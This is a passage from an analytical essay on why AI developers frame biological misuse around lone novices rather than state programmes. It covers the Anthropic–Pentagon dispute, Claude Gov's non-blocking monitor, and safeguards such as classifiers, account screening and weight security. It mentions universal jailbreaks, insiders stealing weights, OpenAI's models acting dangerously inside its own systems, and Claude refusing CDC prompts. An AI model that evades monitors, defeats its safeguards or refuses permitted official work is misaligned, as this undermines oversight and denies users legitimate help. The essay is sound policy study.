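| June and July 2025 | Anthropic's state threshold stays in force | The Pentagon makes awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
| February and March 2026 | Anthropic drops the words "state programs" | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic |
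| April to June 2026 | No change to OpenAI's thresholds | OpenAI launches a biology model, a biodefence programme and a biodefence plan |

The framing came before any developer had a Pentagon contract, so no developer adopted it to protect an existing contract. A developer could have adopted it with future contracts in mind, but OpenAI's stated policy in 2023 was to turn military customers away, and Anthropic's first example of misuse included governments.

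Government influence is more likely to have come through expert advice. The specialists who tested the early models come from a small field that does much of its work for governments. Anthropic's testers included Gryphon Scientific, whose 2016 assessment Righetti drew on. A specialist who thought that states often had the necessary skill already would direct a company's attention to individuals without thinking about contracts. That advice was itself the technical case for putting novices first, so the dates can't separate government influence from technical reasoning.

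Events in 2025 count more heavily against the charge. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, dates the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov from March 2025. Anthropic added its state threshold the same month, and kept it while it won top-secret clearance for its facilities and a Pentagon award. Meta also mentions state actors in its threat scenarios and supplies the American armed forces, so naming states as attackers did not prevent either company from supplying a government.

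A critic could answer that everyone involved took "state programs" to mean other countries' programmes. That is probably true, but it changes the accusation. If Anthropic could name states and still give its own government the benefit of the doubt, the political convenience comes from an unwritten exemption for that government, which would remain even if every company's policy replaced "novice" with "state".

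Anthropic published its rewritten policy, which dropped the state threshold, on February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to argue about the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude. The timing looks suspicious, but dropping "state programs" would have been a strange concession, because the account of the meeting that the court accepted covers surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic gave way on neither. A comprehensive rewrite also takes longer to prepare than the last weeks of a contract dispute would allow, although the final wording could have changed late.

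### What may a government user do?

*Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lets Anthropic write contracts that relax its rules for selected government bodies, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis. The other bans remain, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic does consider what a government might do with a model. Before it agrees to an exception, it looks at the agency's legal powers and willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, and the amount of independent and democratic oversight.

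The published exceptions also apply only to models at ASL-2, which is below the tier Anthropic uses for models that might help novices make biological weapons. On a plain reading, no government can get looser terms for the models with the most biological knowledge.

The Pentagon's version of the policy permitted more than the published one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as foreign intelligence analysis. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

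The enforcement supports the charge better than the wording does. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that scores each prompt for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. For Claude Gov, the usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. If a military biologist used Claude Gov for a forbidden project, Anthropic wouldn't know, and the obstacles would be whatever caution remained from the model's training, the department's own rules and the law.

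Secrecy is the obvious innocent explanation, since no intelligence agency can let a supplier read its classified questions. But a company that seriously expected a state to misuse its model for biology would find that restriction hard to accept, and Anthropic accepted it during the eleven months when its own policy listed state programmes as a threat.

In a small incident in 2025, safeguards meant for the public affected an official user. Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, did not describe the prompts in her account of the facts, so they may have had nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. Exempting a public health agency was reasonable in any case,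 but the exemption depended on who the user was.

### Does attention to biology hide military AI?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the fullest published argument that a focus on exotic weapons helps military AI escape scrutiny. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Meredith Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. They argue that debate about military uses of commercial AI has concentrated on whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a risk they consider hypothetical. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

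Khlaaf and her co-authors base their argument on the remedies that each worry produces. Fear of exotic weapons led policymakers to propose reporting rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and limits on releasing model weights. President Biden's 2023 order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model reached the threshold in 2024, so military uses of existing models did not have to be reported. The rules also did not address what Khlaaf and her co-authors consider the real source of danger, the personal data in commercial training sets, which could help an army or its enemy identify and track people. They found no reliable way to prevent a trained model from exposing such data, and concluded that governments might have to keep military systems separate from commercial models.

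The paper's main evidence of harm is Israel's use of three systems in Gaza, called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. None of these is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, as the paper acknowledges. For commercial models it relies mostly on proposals and sales pitches, such as Microsoft's suggestion that OpenAI's image generator could help the Pentagon's computers interpret a battlefield. In 2024 the military danger from commercial models was therefore also partly a forecast, although armed forces were much closer to causing that harm than any novice was to making a biological weapon with a chatbot.

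*Mind the Gap* is often the nearest thing critics have to a published version of the commercial charge, but it differs in two ways. Khlaaf and colleagues leave the motive open, writing that the omission of military uses might be a way to weaken regulation or simple oversight. They also object to the whole category of exotic weapons, whoever the attacker is. Their complaint would stand even if every developer rewrote its biological threshold around state programmes, because targeting and surveillance would still be missing.

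The best reply is that different rules govern biological terrorism and military AI. A company's catastrophic-risk policy covers misuse the company wants to prevent, while governments conduct military targeting openly, under the laws of war and their own chains of command. Biden's order also commissioned a separate memorandum on AI in national security. The White House issued it in October 2024, the month the paper appeared, with a list of uses forbidden to military and intelligence agencies. The fiercest public argument about an AI company in 2026 concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that biology had displaced those subjects.

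That last point helps the companies less than it seems to. In the 2026 dispute Anthropic objected to surveillance of Americans and to weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. It did not object to AI that analyses foreign intelligence or plans operations, or to targeting that a human approves. Most of what worried Khlaaf and her co-authors was among the uses Anthropic accepted. Someone can accept that biology didn't cause this and still agree with them that it got too little attention.

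### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic risked losing its largest government customer over possible misuse. That would be surprising if the lone-actor framing led companies to treat governments as harmless.

The Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If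 it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei (2026) published his refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the day before the deadline. He wrote that military decisions belong to the government, and he supported foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He objected to surveillance for a different reason. The government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that this was legal only because the law had not kept up.

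Amodei's reasoning may explain why Anthropic drew no comparable line in biology. An "all lawful uses" clause would have permitted surveillance that he thought should be illegal. It wouldn't have permitted biological weapons, because making them has been a federal crime since 1990 and the United States belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention. The law leaves a gap only for work that an agency calls defensive but others might not, like the bomblets. The two sides don't appear to have argued over that gap. If the general ban on designing weapons was among the restrictions Anthropic offered to drop, the main limit on the government's biological work with Claude would have been its own reading of the law.

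The government's punishment of Anthropic went beyond cancelling its contract. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here".

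The courts have split, but they were interpreting different definitions. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that one of the two laws didn't allow the designation. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person", which the appeals court took to include a supplier without hostile intent. The majority also thought that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term, not for speaking out.

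On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the request. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

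The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander can't depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide which lawful missions its product will serve. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Lin pointed out, however, that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She found the attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from every defence contractor illegal.

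The dispute is good evidence against the broad version of the charge. Anthropic publicly treated its own government as a possible abuser of AI and accepted heavy losses. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A company of that size doesn't need the Pentagon's money, though it has good reason to avoid its hostility.

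The appeals court's reasoning makes that hostility more relevant to biology. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the CDC incident, which Anthropic had already dealt with. Under the decision, a model that refuses an official user can count as a national security risk, even if nobody meant any harm. A company that monitored government biologists as closely as it monitors the public would now be taking a legal risk as well as a commercial one.

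This pressure arrived three years after the framing did, so it can't explain the original choice, but it could help explain why the framing lasts. The Pentagon's preference also affects which companies supply it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Employees at other companies wanted similar limits, and Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) mentions a letter from more than 100 Google workers to the company's chief scientist. The dispute could happen without anyone mentioning biology, and a company that keeps quiet about what its own government might do with a pathogen model avoids a similar fight.

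Michael has since broadened his public complaint. Freedom Bunker, reposting coverage of a CNBC interview on November 20, quotes him as objecting that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Judge Lin described a much narrower disagreement, in which Anthropic had already agreed to drop all but two of the main limits. Either Anthropic's offer lapsed when the talks collapsed or Michael was describing the company's general policy.

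### What do governments gain?

Governments also benefit from the attention to biological terrorism, starting with their institutes for testing AI models. Biological risk was well suited to be the institutes' first task because it was alarming, easy to explain to a minister and free of party politics, and because outsiders could not test it fully without secret knowledge. The testing agreements gave officials early access to the most capable models, which any government would want for other reasons too.

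AI-related biological risk also remained a US government priority after a change of administration that ended much else. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, dropping "Safety" from its title, but told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The subject may have survived because it was politically convenient, or because officials of both parties had looked at the evidence and been worried by it. The new remit also covered threats from foreign adversaries, so the institute would have gained nothing by confining itself to terrorists.

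Companies depend on these partnerships more than the governments do. Only the state can check whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, because a company can't lawfully know the answers. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. If those orders covered safety testing, a dispute about surveillance interrupted that testing. A developer in that position would hesitate to describe its partner agencies as a threat.

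Larger biodefence budgets were the earliest gain. American spending on civilian biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year before the anthrax letters to several billion soon afterwards, and the number of high-security laboratories grew with it. If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, the response gave many more people the kind of access he had. Few officials had an interest in pointing this out, although for most of those years nobody knew where the letters had come from.

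AI companies have now entered the same market. OpenAI invested in two young biodefence companies, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, in autumn 2025. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, and in May a programme called Rosalind Biodefense for trusted developers. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in June, OpenAI proposes to give vetted institutions access to stronger biological models and to help them develop medicines and vaccines, spot outbreaks sooner and prepare for emergencies. It also asks governments to pay for testing facilities, support manufacturing and modernise how they buy such tools. Its intended partners include public health agencies, national laboratories and "defense-science organizations".

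A company that warns about a danger and sells the protection has an obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI's plan hardly depends on the lone-actor framing. OpenAI defines biological threats as natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse, and mentions neither terrorists nor states. The closest it comes to naming an attacker is "less responsible actors". A vaccine works the same way whoever released the pathogen, and a defence ministry might spend more readily out of fear of a hostile state's programme than out of fear of a graduate using a chatbot. OpenAI benefits commercially when people worry about biology, but gains little from their worrying about amateurs in particular.

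The plan does assume that the institutions OpenAI trusts have good intentions. OpenAI intends to choose partners with a clearly defensive or public-benefit mission, limit projects to defined tasks, and have experts review the results. It promises "appropriate monitoring" and keeps the power to narrow or withdraw access. If it applies those terms to defence laboratories, it will know more about their work than Anthropic could know about the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov. It is doubtful that a defence ministry would accept those terms for secret projects, given how the Pentagon reacted to two restrictions it could have ignored without Anthropic finding out.

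OpenAI also sets one firm biological limit on approved users, including government scientists. They may not use its models to design, plan, carry out or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI has therefore considered that a trusted laboratory might do something dangerous. But it takes its definition of such research from Trump's executive order of May 2025 "or any successor" framework from the US government, so a later administration could loosen the limit on its own scientists by adopting a narrower definition.

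## Does the framing match the safeguards that companies can build?

AI companies have five main ways to keep their models from helping someone make a biological weapon. They can train a model to refuse, add classifiers, screen accounts, vet the users who get fewer restrictions, and protect the model's weights. All five work best against an outsider with modest means. This is the basis of the engineering charge that developers described the attacker they could stop. The fit doesn't prove the charge, because a company that feared amateurs for good reasons would build the same tools.

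### Refusal training and classifiers

Developers do refusal training before they release a model, using examples to teach it to decline dangerous requests by itself. The hard cases are questions that could serve either medicine or a weapon, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists training for such "dual-use" requests among the company's safeguards. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes the rules for ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. OpenAI sorted biological content like a traffic light, blocking direct requests for help with weapons, usually allowing only general answers to legitimate questions that could be dangerous, and answering basic science questions freely.

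Refusal training adds little to the cost of running a model, because no second model has to check the answers, but it hinders honest scientists when they ask a detailed question and get a vague reply. The method works best against attackers who depend on the details, because a vague answer stops a novice who doesn't know what to do next, while a professional can often fill in the rest.

Classifiers cost more. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company made the ones it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Staff listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained separate language models on them. These models read the user's messages and Claude's answers during the conversation and block harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They add what Anthropic called "moderate"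 computing costs and sometimes block harmless work. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for known ones, and runs slower checks on past conversations.

Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, including some from the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit SecureBio, about how someone might use a model to make a weapon. It concluded that making one takes a lot of knowledge and skill, that attempts often fail, and that AI would help mostly through repeated conversations over a long time. Its classifiers are therefore meant to stop people from getting long chains of weapons advice. Anthropic doesn't aim to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

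This design suits a beginner who needs guidance from start to finish. An expert stuck on one problem needs much less help. The classifiers may still block an expert's question, since they judge the content of a conversation, but Anthropic didn't design them with experts in mind.

### Account screening and trusted access

According to Teran, OpenAI also expects that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained use of its models, so it looks for patterns over time as well as single dangerous questions. Automated monitors flag conversations about biology and check whether the answers break OpenAI's rules. Human reviewers also watch for violations, and OpenAI can suspend an account or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

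Screening is well suited to catching a graduate who returns to the same subject every evening. It is poorly suited to stopping a state laboratory, because the staff would probably sound like other working biologists, and a government that lost an account would still have its scientists and equipment. Companies that screen have to pay reviewers and reduce customers' privacy, since they can't detect a pattern over several months without keeping records. Anthropic says that privacy rules and limits on how long it keeps data restrict its monitoring of past conversations.

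Teran reports that OpenAI identified two main ways ChatGPT Agent could be misused, by helping beginners and by making it easier for experts to create, modify and use known biological agents. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, only help to beginners would bring a model to the High threshold. OpenAI considered a wider range of attackers when it designed the safeguards than when it set the threshold, which is evidence against the idea that its tools had narrowed its view of the danger.

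Anthropic offers trusted access to organisations it already deals with, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy. It then lifts particular classifier blocks, continues to monitor the users, and can restore the blocks if it suspects misuse. Vetting takes staff time, but a company recovers some of the cost by keeping customers whom the classifiers would otherwise drive away.

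Vetting can catch only attackers who have no respectable employer. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he was an attacker with a respectable employer, and most scientists in a state programme have one too. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. An institute like that could show a public health mission, good security and a clean record. American and British developers would be unlikely to approve a Russian institute today, but they would be refusing it because of its nationality rather than anything the vetting found.

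### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the other four safeguards. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for Opus 4. One gives employees only temporary access to the weights, and only after a second person approves the request. Another limits how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would have to move an unusual amount of data, which gives security staff a chance to notice and block the theft.

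Anthropic had expected this level of security to occupy 5 to 10% of its employees, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%. Better protection would also slow research. Anthropic thinks it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, which would make everyday work with them harder.

Weight security is the only one of the five safeguards that a company could aim mainly at governments. A government that wants an unrestricted model but can't build or download one as good has to steal it, and only the developer can stop that theft. The limits companies set on weight security are therefore the best evidence of which attackers they are willing to pay to resist.

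### Which came first, the attacker or the safeguards?

Developers were describing untrained attackers before they had most of these tools. When OpenAI wrote about people without formal scientific training in March 2023, it already trained its models to refuse and could ban accounts. Those were general measures against misuse that would have suited almost any attacker who used the public service. Anthropic's researchers published their classifier method in early 2025, and OpenAI introduced its traffic-light rules that July. No company could have chosen the novice in 2023 to match safeguards it hadn't yet invented, although it might have guessed what kind it would be able to build.

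In principle, Anthropic also identified the danger first and decided on the safeguards afterwards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of its 2026 rewrite, describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain ability. But the order of a policy's clauses doesn't show the order in which its writers thought of them. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", so it had considered feasibility when deciding what to require.

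The same version made it harder to ignore an inconvenient attacker. Before staff could conclude that a model was below a threshold, they had to make "a compelling case" that they had not overlooked any threat model that carried substantial risk. Read literally, this rule forbids leaving out state attackers because the company can't stop them. OpenAI also doesn't limit its tracking to harms it can prevent. But it does require that the danger be measurable, which could favour a focus on novices because, as Sørensen said, they are easier to test.

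Feasibility probably mattered more at the higher threshold. Anthropic explained its 2026 rewrite, which removed state programmes, partly by saying that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections. This explains the removal of state programmes better than it explains the focus on novices, which was in the policies from the beginning.

### Why Anthropic's security standard left out some states

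The ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4, include a security standard that specifies which thieves the company should be able to keep out. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing. It explained that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

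The technical case for putting novices first also applies to theft. If a model adds little for a weapons programme that already has experts, the programme would do little biological harm by stealing it. Whenever Anthropic put a model under ASL-3, it also had to check that the model hadn't reached the next threshold, which in biology meant substantial help to state programmes. If the model had reached it, Anthropic expected to require stronger security, so a lack of protection against states would not have been a permanent policy.

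The test could not support the reason, because a model could pass it and still give a state important help. In an appendix, Anthropic defined substantial help as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". Passing therefore shows only that a model would not be transformative for a state. Such a model could still save a competent programme a year of work and meaningfully increase the government's ability to do harm.

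When Anthropic removed state programmes from its thresholds in February 2026, it also removed the test that had justified leaving those states' hackers out of the security standard. Anthropic may still test how much a model would help an existing state programme, but its policy no longer requires this.

Anthropic has given two reasons for doing less about states. In 2025 it said that states would gain little from the model, and in 2026 that a single company might not be able to stop them. The reasons are compatible because the first was about the models of the time and the second about more capable ones. But a reader who saw only one of them would conclude either that the danger was small (2025) or that it was serious and nobody was dealing with it (2026).

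### The change to the standard in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed the security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a government's control. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees with no such access.

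Anthropic justified the change with the novice threat model, in which the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft of the weights. It also argued that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk.

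Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objected the day after Opus 4 was released. He welcomed the new protections but wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could access these systems, or exactly what the systems were. Greenblatt thought the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's access. A company that isn't secure against its own staff may therefore not be secure against the gangs that the standard still covered.

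Greenblatt suspected that the security Anthropic had ready would meet the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have been breaking its own policy before it changed the wording. He didn't claim to know this, and Anthropic might, for example, have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep.

On biology, Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to Anthropic's view that weight security matters little when the danger is an amateur. His main concern was that a stolen model could speed up AI research by a less careful company or a hostile government. He added that even if thieves took the weights for such reasons, copies could then spread and give novices a model without safeguards.

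Anthropic was right that the number of possible attackers matters most. In Righetti's estimate of the danger from novices, most of the future risk comes from the millions of people who might get useful help. A gang that stole a model and kept it to itself would add only one group of possible attackers, but if it published the weights, all of those people could use them. Anthropic expects to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but it would have no way to undo the publication of a model. So even if theft is much less likely than a jailbreak, the harm could last far longer.

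Anthropic had recognised this danger that month in its report on the new safeguards, where it wrote that stolen weights could give malicious actors "persistent and unfettered access", which would allow the long, harmful conversations at the centre of its threat model. That doesn't contradict the argument about numbers, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the threat from novices is no reason to guard against employees who can reach the weights.

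Greenblatt's point about timing was also fair. A requirement that loosens just before it first applies looks as though someone adjusted it to fit what the company had built. Nothing public shows whether that happened. People outside Anthropic noticed the change because the company publishes a log of its policy changes, and Greenblatt gave it credit for that. He thought that most other developers had worse policies, and that a temporary weakness in security for Opus 4 was not a very big deal.

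For the engineering charge, this is the best-documented case of a developer using the novice threat model to justify a weaker safeguard. It doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the threat model for that purpose, because its threshold for people with basic technical training dated from the previous October. But it does show how a threat model adopted for good reasons can become convenient later. Once a company has defined the danger in its policy as a large number of amateurs, it is hard to justify spending on protections that don't affect amateurs.

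### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

In its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For the novice threshold, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to keep meeting its own recommendation, though it doesn't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

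For novel weapons, the plan falls short of the recommendation, which is meant to withstand even well-staffed attackers. Anthropic thinks withstanding them would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

SL4 is the fourth of five security levels that RAND set out in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company at that level should usually be able to stop.

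| RAND level | Attacker the company should usually be able to stop | Where something similar appears in the biological policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | The starting point for Google DeepMind's standard, which adds some protections |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Roughly Anthropic's ASL-3, apart from employees who can reach the weights |
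| 4 | Routine operations by leading hacking organisations, mainly those of states | Anthropic's advice to the industry on novel weapons |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Nowhere |

Even level 4 would not reliably stop a leading power that made the theft a priority. Anthropic's advice to the industry is therefore also a compromise, though it is much more demanding than the company's own plan.

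Anthropic attributes the difference to competition. If one careful developer paused to build strong protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic has promised to hold itself to something like the industry standard in certain situations, including when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. That particular promise covers only models that can automate AI research, so a model that could replace a leading weapons scientist would not trigger it.

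Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the same argument applies to novices. A graduate whom Claude refuses can try a competitor's model with weaker safeguards, yet Anthropic says it will protect against novices whatever its competitors do. Anthropic probably treats the two threats differently because novices are less of a burden to stop. Classifiers add moderately to the computing bill, whereas security against state hackers could slow down everyone who works with the weights. Anthropic may be right that taking on this burden alone would do little good, but the result still fits the engineering charge, since the company makes a firm commitment on novices and only gives advice on state hackers.

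Anthropic does plan to work on stopping the strongest states, under its separate threshold for automated research. It promises ambitious projects to find new ways of protecting its systems against "the world's best-resourced attackers". If those projects succeed, the weights will also be safer from a government that wants them for biological weapons, which could close the gap in the biological safeguards.

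### Do Google DeepMind and OpenAI show the same gap?

Google DeepMind recommends one security level for each threshold, rather than publishing a plan for itself and a separate recommendation for the industry. Google DeepMind (2025) described these levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 revision raised the level for misuse to "2+", which adds protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. The company recommends the same biological standard for itself and the industry only because that standard doesn't cover attacks by states. This is consistent with its thresholds, which concern attackers with low to medium resources. It strengthened its protection against insiders eleven months after Anthropic had weakened its own, although the two companies may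 define insiders differently.

Google DeepMind can release a model whose security is below the level it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models. Like Anthropic, it argues that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them. But a standard that depends on what competitors do can stay low for as long as every company waits for another to improve its security first.

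On paper, OpenAI makes the toughest promise, which is to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It doesn't make the strongest protections conditional on industry-wide agreement. But the promise is tough partly because it is vague. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify what a Critical standard would contain, so nobody can tell whether it would be meant to keep out a state. OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

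A threat to computer security tested this promise in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI later said it had restarted the run on August 28. The pause shows that OpenAI will delay important work when it thinks the danger is close, which counts against the claim that developers only acknowledge threats they can handle without much disruption. It also suggests that "halt" may mean stopping for only a few weeks. The danger in August came largely from OpenAI's own models acting inside its systems, so the episode is a poor guide to what the company would do about a foreign weapons programme.

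### Should companies leave states to governments?

An innocent explanation for the focus on lone terrorists is that a company should work on the part of a danger it can reduce. An AI company can block a graduate's dangerous question, but it can't inspect a foreign laboratory, recruit an informant, impose sanctions or threaten retaliation. Intelligence services and diplomats can try to do these things. A company that promised in its safety policy to counter state weapons programmes couldn't keep that promise, and might neglect work it could do well.

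The policies give this explanation some support. Anthropic plans to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to novel weapons. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Both companies openly leave part of the problem to governments. Pandemic preparedness also helps regardless of who released the pathogen, so a company that can't stop a state can still reduce the harm the state might do.

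The division of labour doesn't work for protecting model weights. A government can warn Anthropic about hackers and help it defend itself, but Anthropic has to secure its own computers. If a state steals a model, the developer's security has failed. Treaties are a weak substitute for that security, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and covers weapons, not AI models. A company can fairly say that it needs a government's help to resist another government, but it is still responsible for protecting its own product from theft.

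Governments also need to know what the models can do. A developer sees a new model first and can test it without safeguards. If the developer tests mainly whether the model helps graduates, officials may have to find out for themselves whether it would help a trained weapons team. Government testing institutes can do some of this work, and may already do so in secret. But an intelligence service deciding whether to worry about a rival's laboratory would want the developer's own estimate of how much the model would speed up an existing state programme, and no published threshold requires Anthropic or OpenAI to make one.

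The innocent explanation therefore justifies the companies' choice of safeguards much better than their choice of attackers, because a company can describe a threat that it can't stop. Anthropic's policy has a format for this, with one column for the danger, one for the company's own limited plan, and one for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic could have kept state programmes in the first column and admitted in the second that it couldn't stop them alone, but it removed them from its thresholds in the same revision that introduced the format.

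## What else could explain the choice?

Developers may also have focused on amateurs for reasons other than not wanting to offend governments or thinking amateurs are the most dangerous. Amateurs are easy to study, and the specialists who advised the companies were already worried about them. A lone attacker also makes a better story than a government program, and fear of amateurs puts competitors that give their models away at a disadvantage.

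### What researchers can measure

A researcher can recruit students and run a randomised trial of how much a chatbot helps novices, as Hong and colleagues did. Anthropic ran trials on a similar principle before it released Claude Opus 4. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company compared novices' performance with an unrestricted model against performance with Google or an older model. Biosecurity experts graded the results, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the new model did significantly better than both.

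Nobody can run a trial to measure how much AI would help a state biological weapons programme. A researcher would first need to know what the programme can achieve without AI, which governments keep secret, and would then have to wait years for a result.

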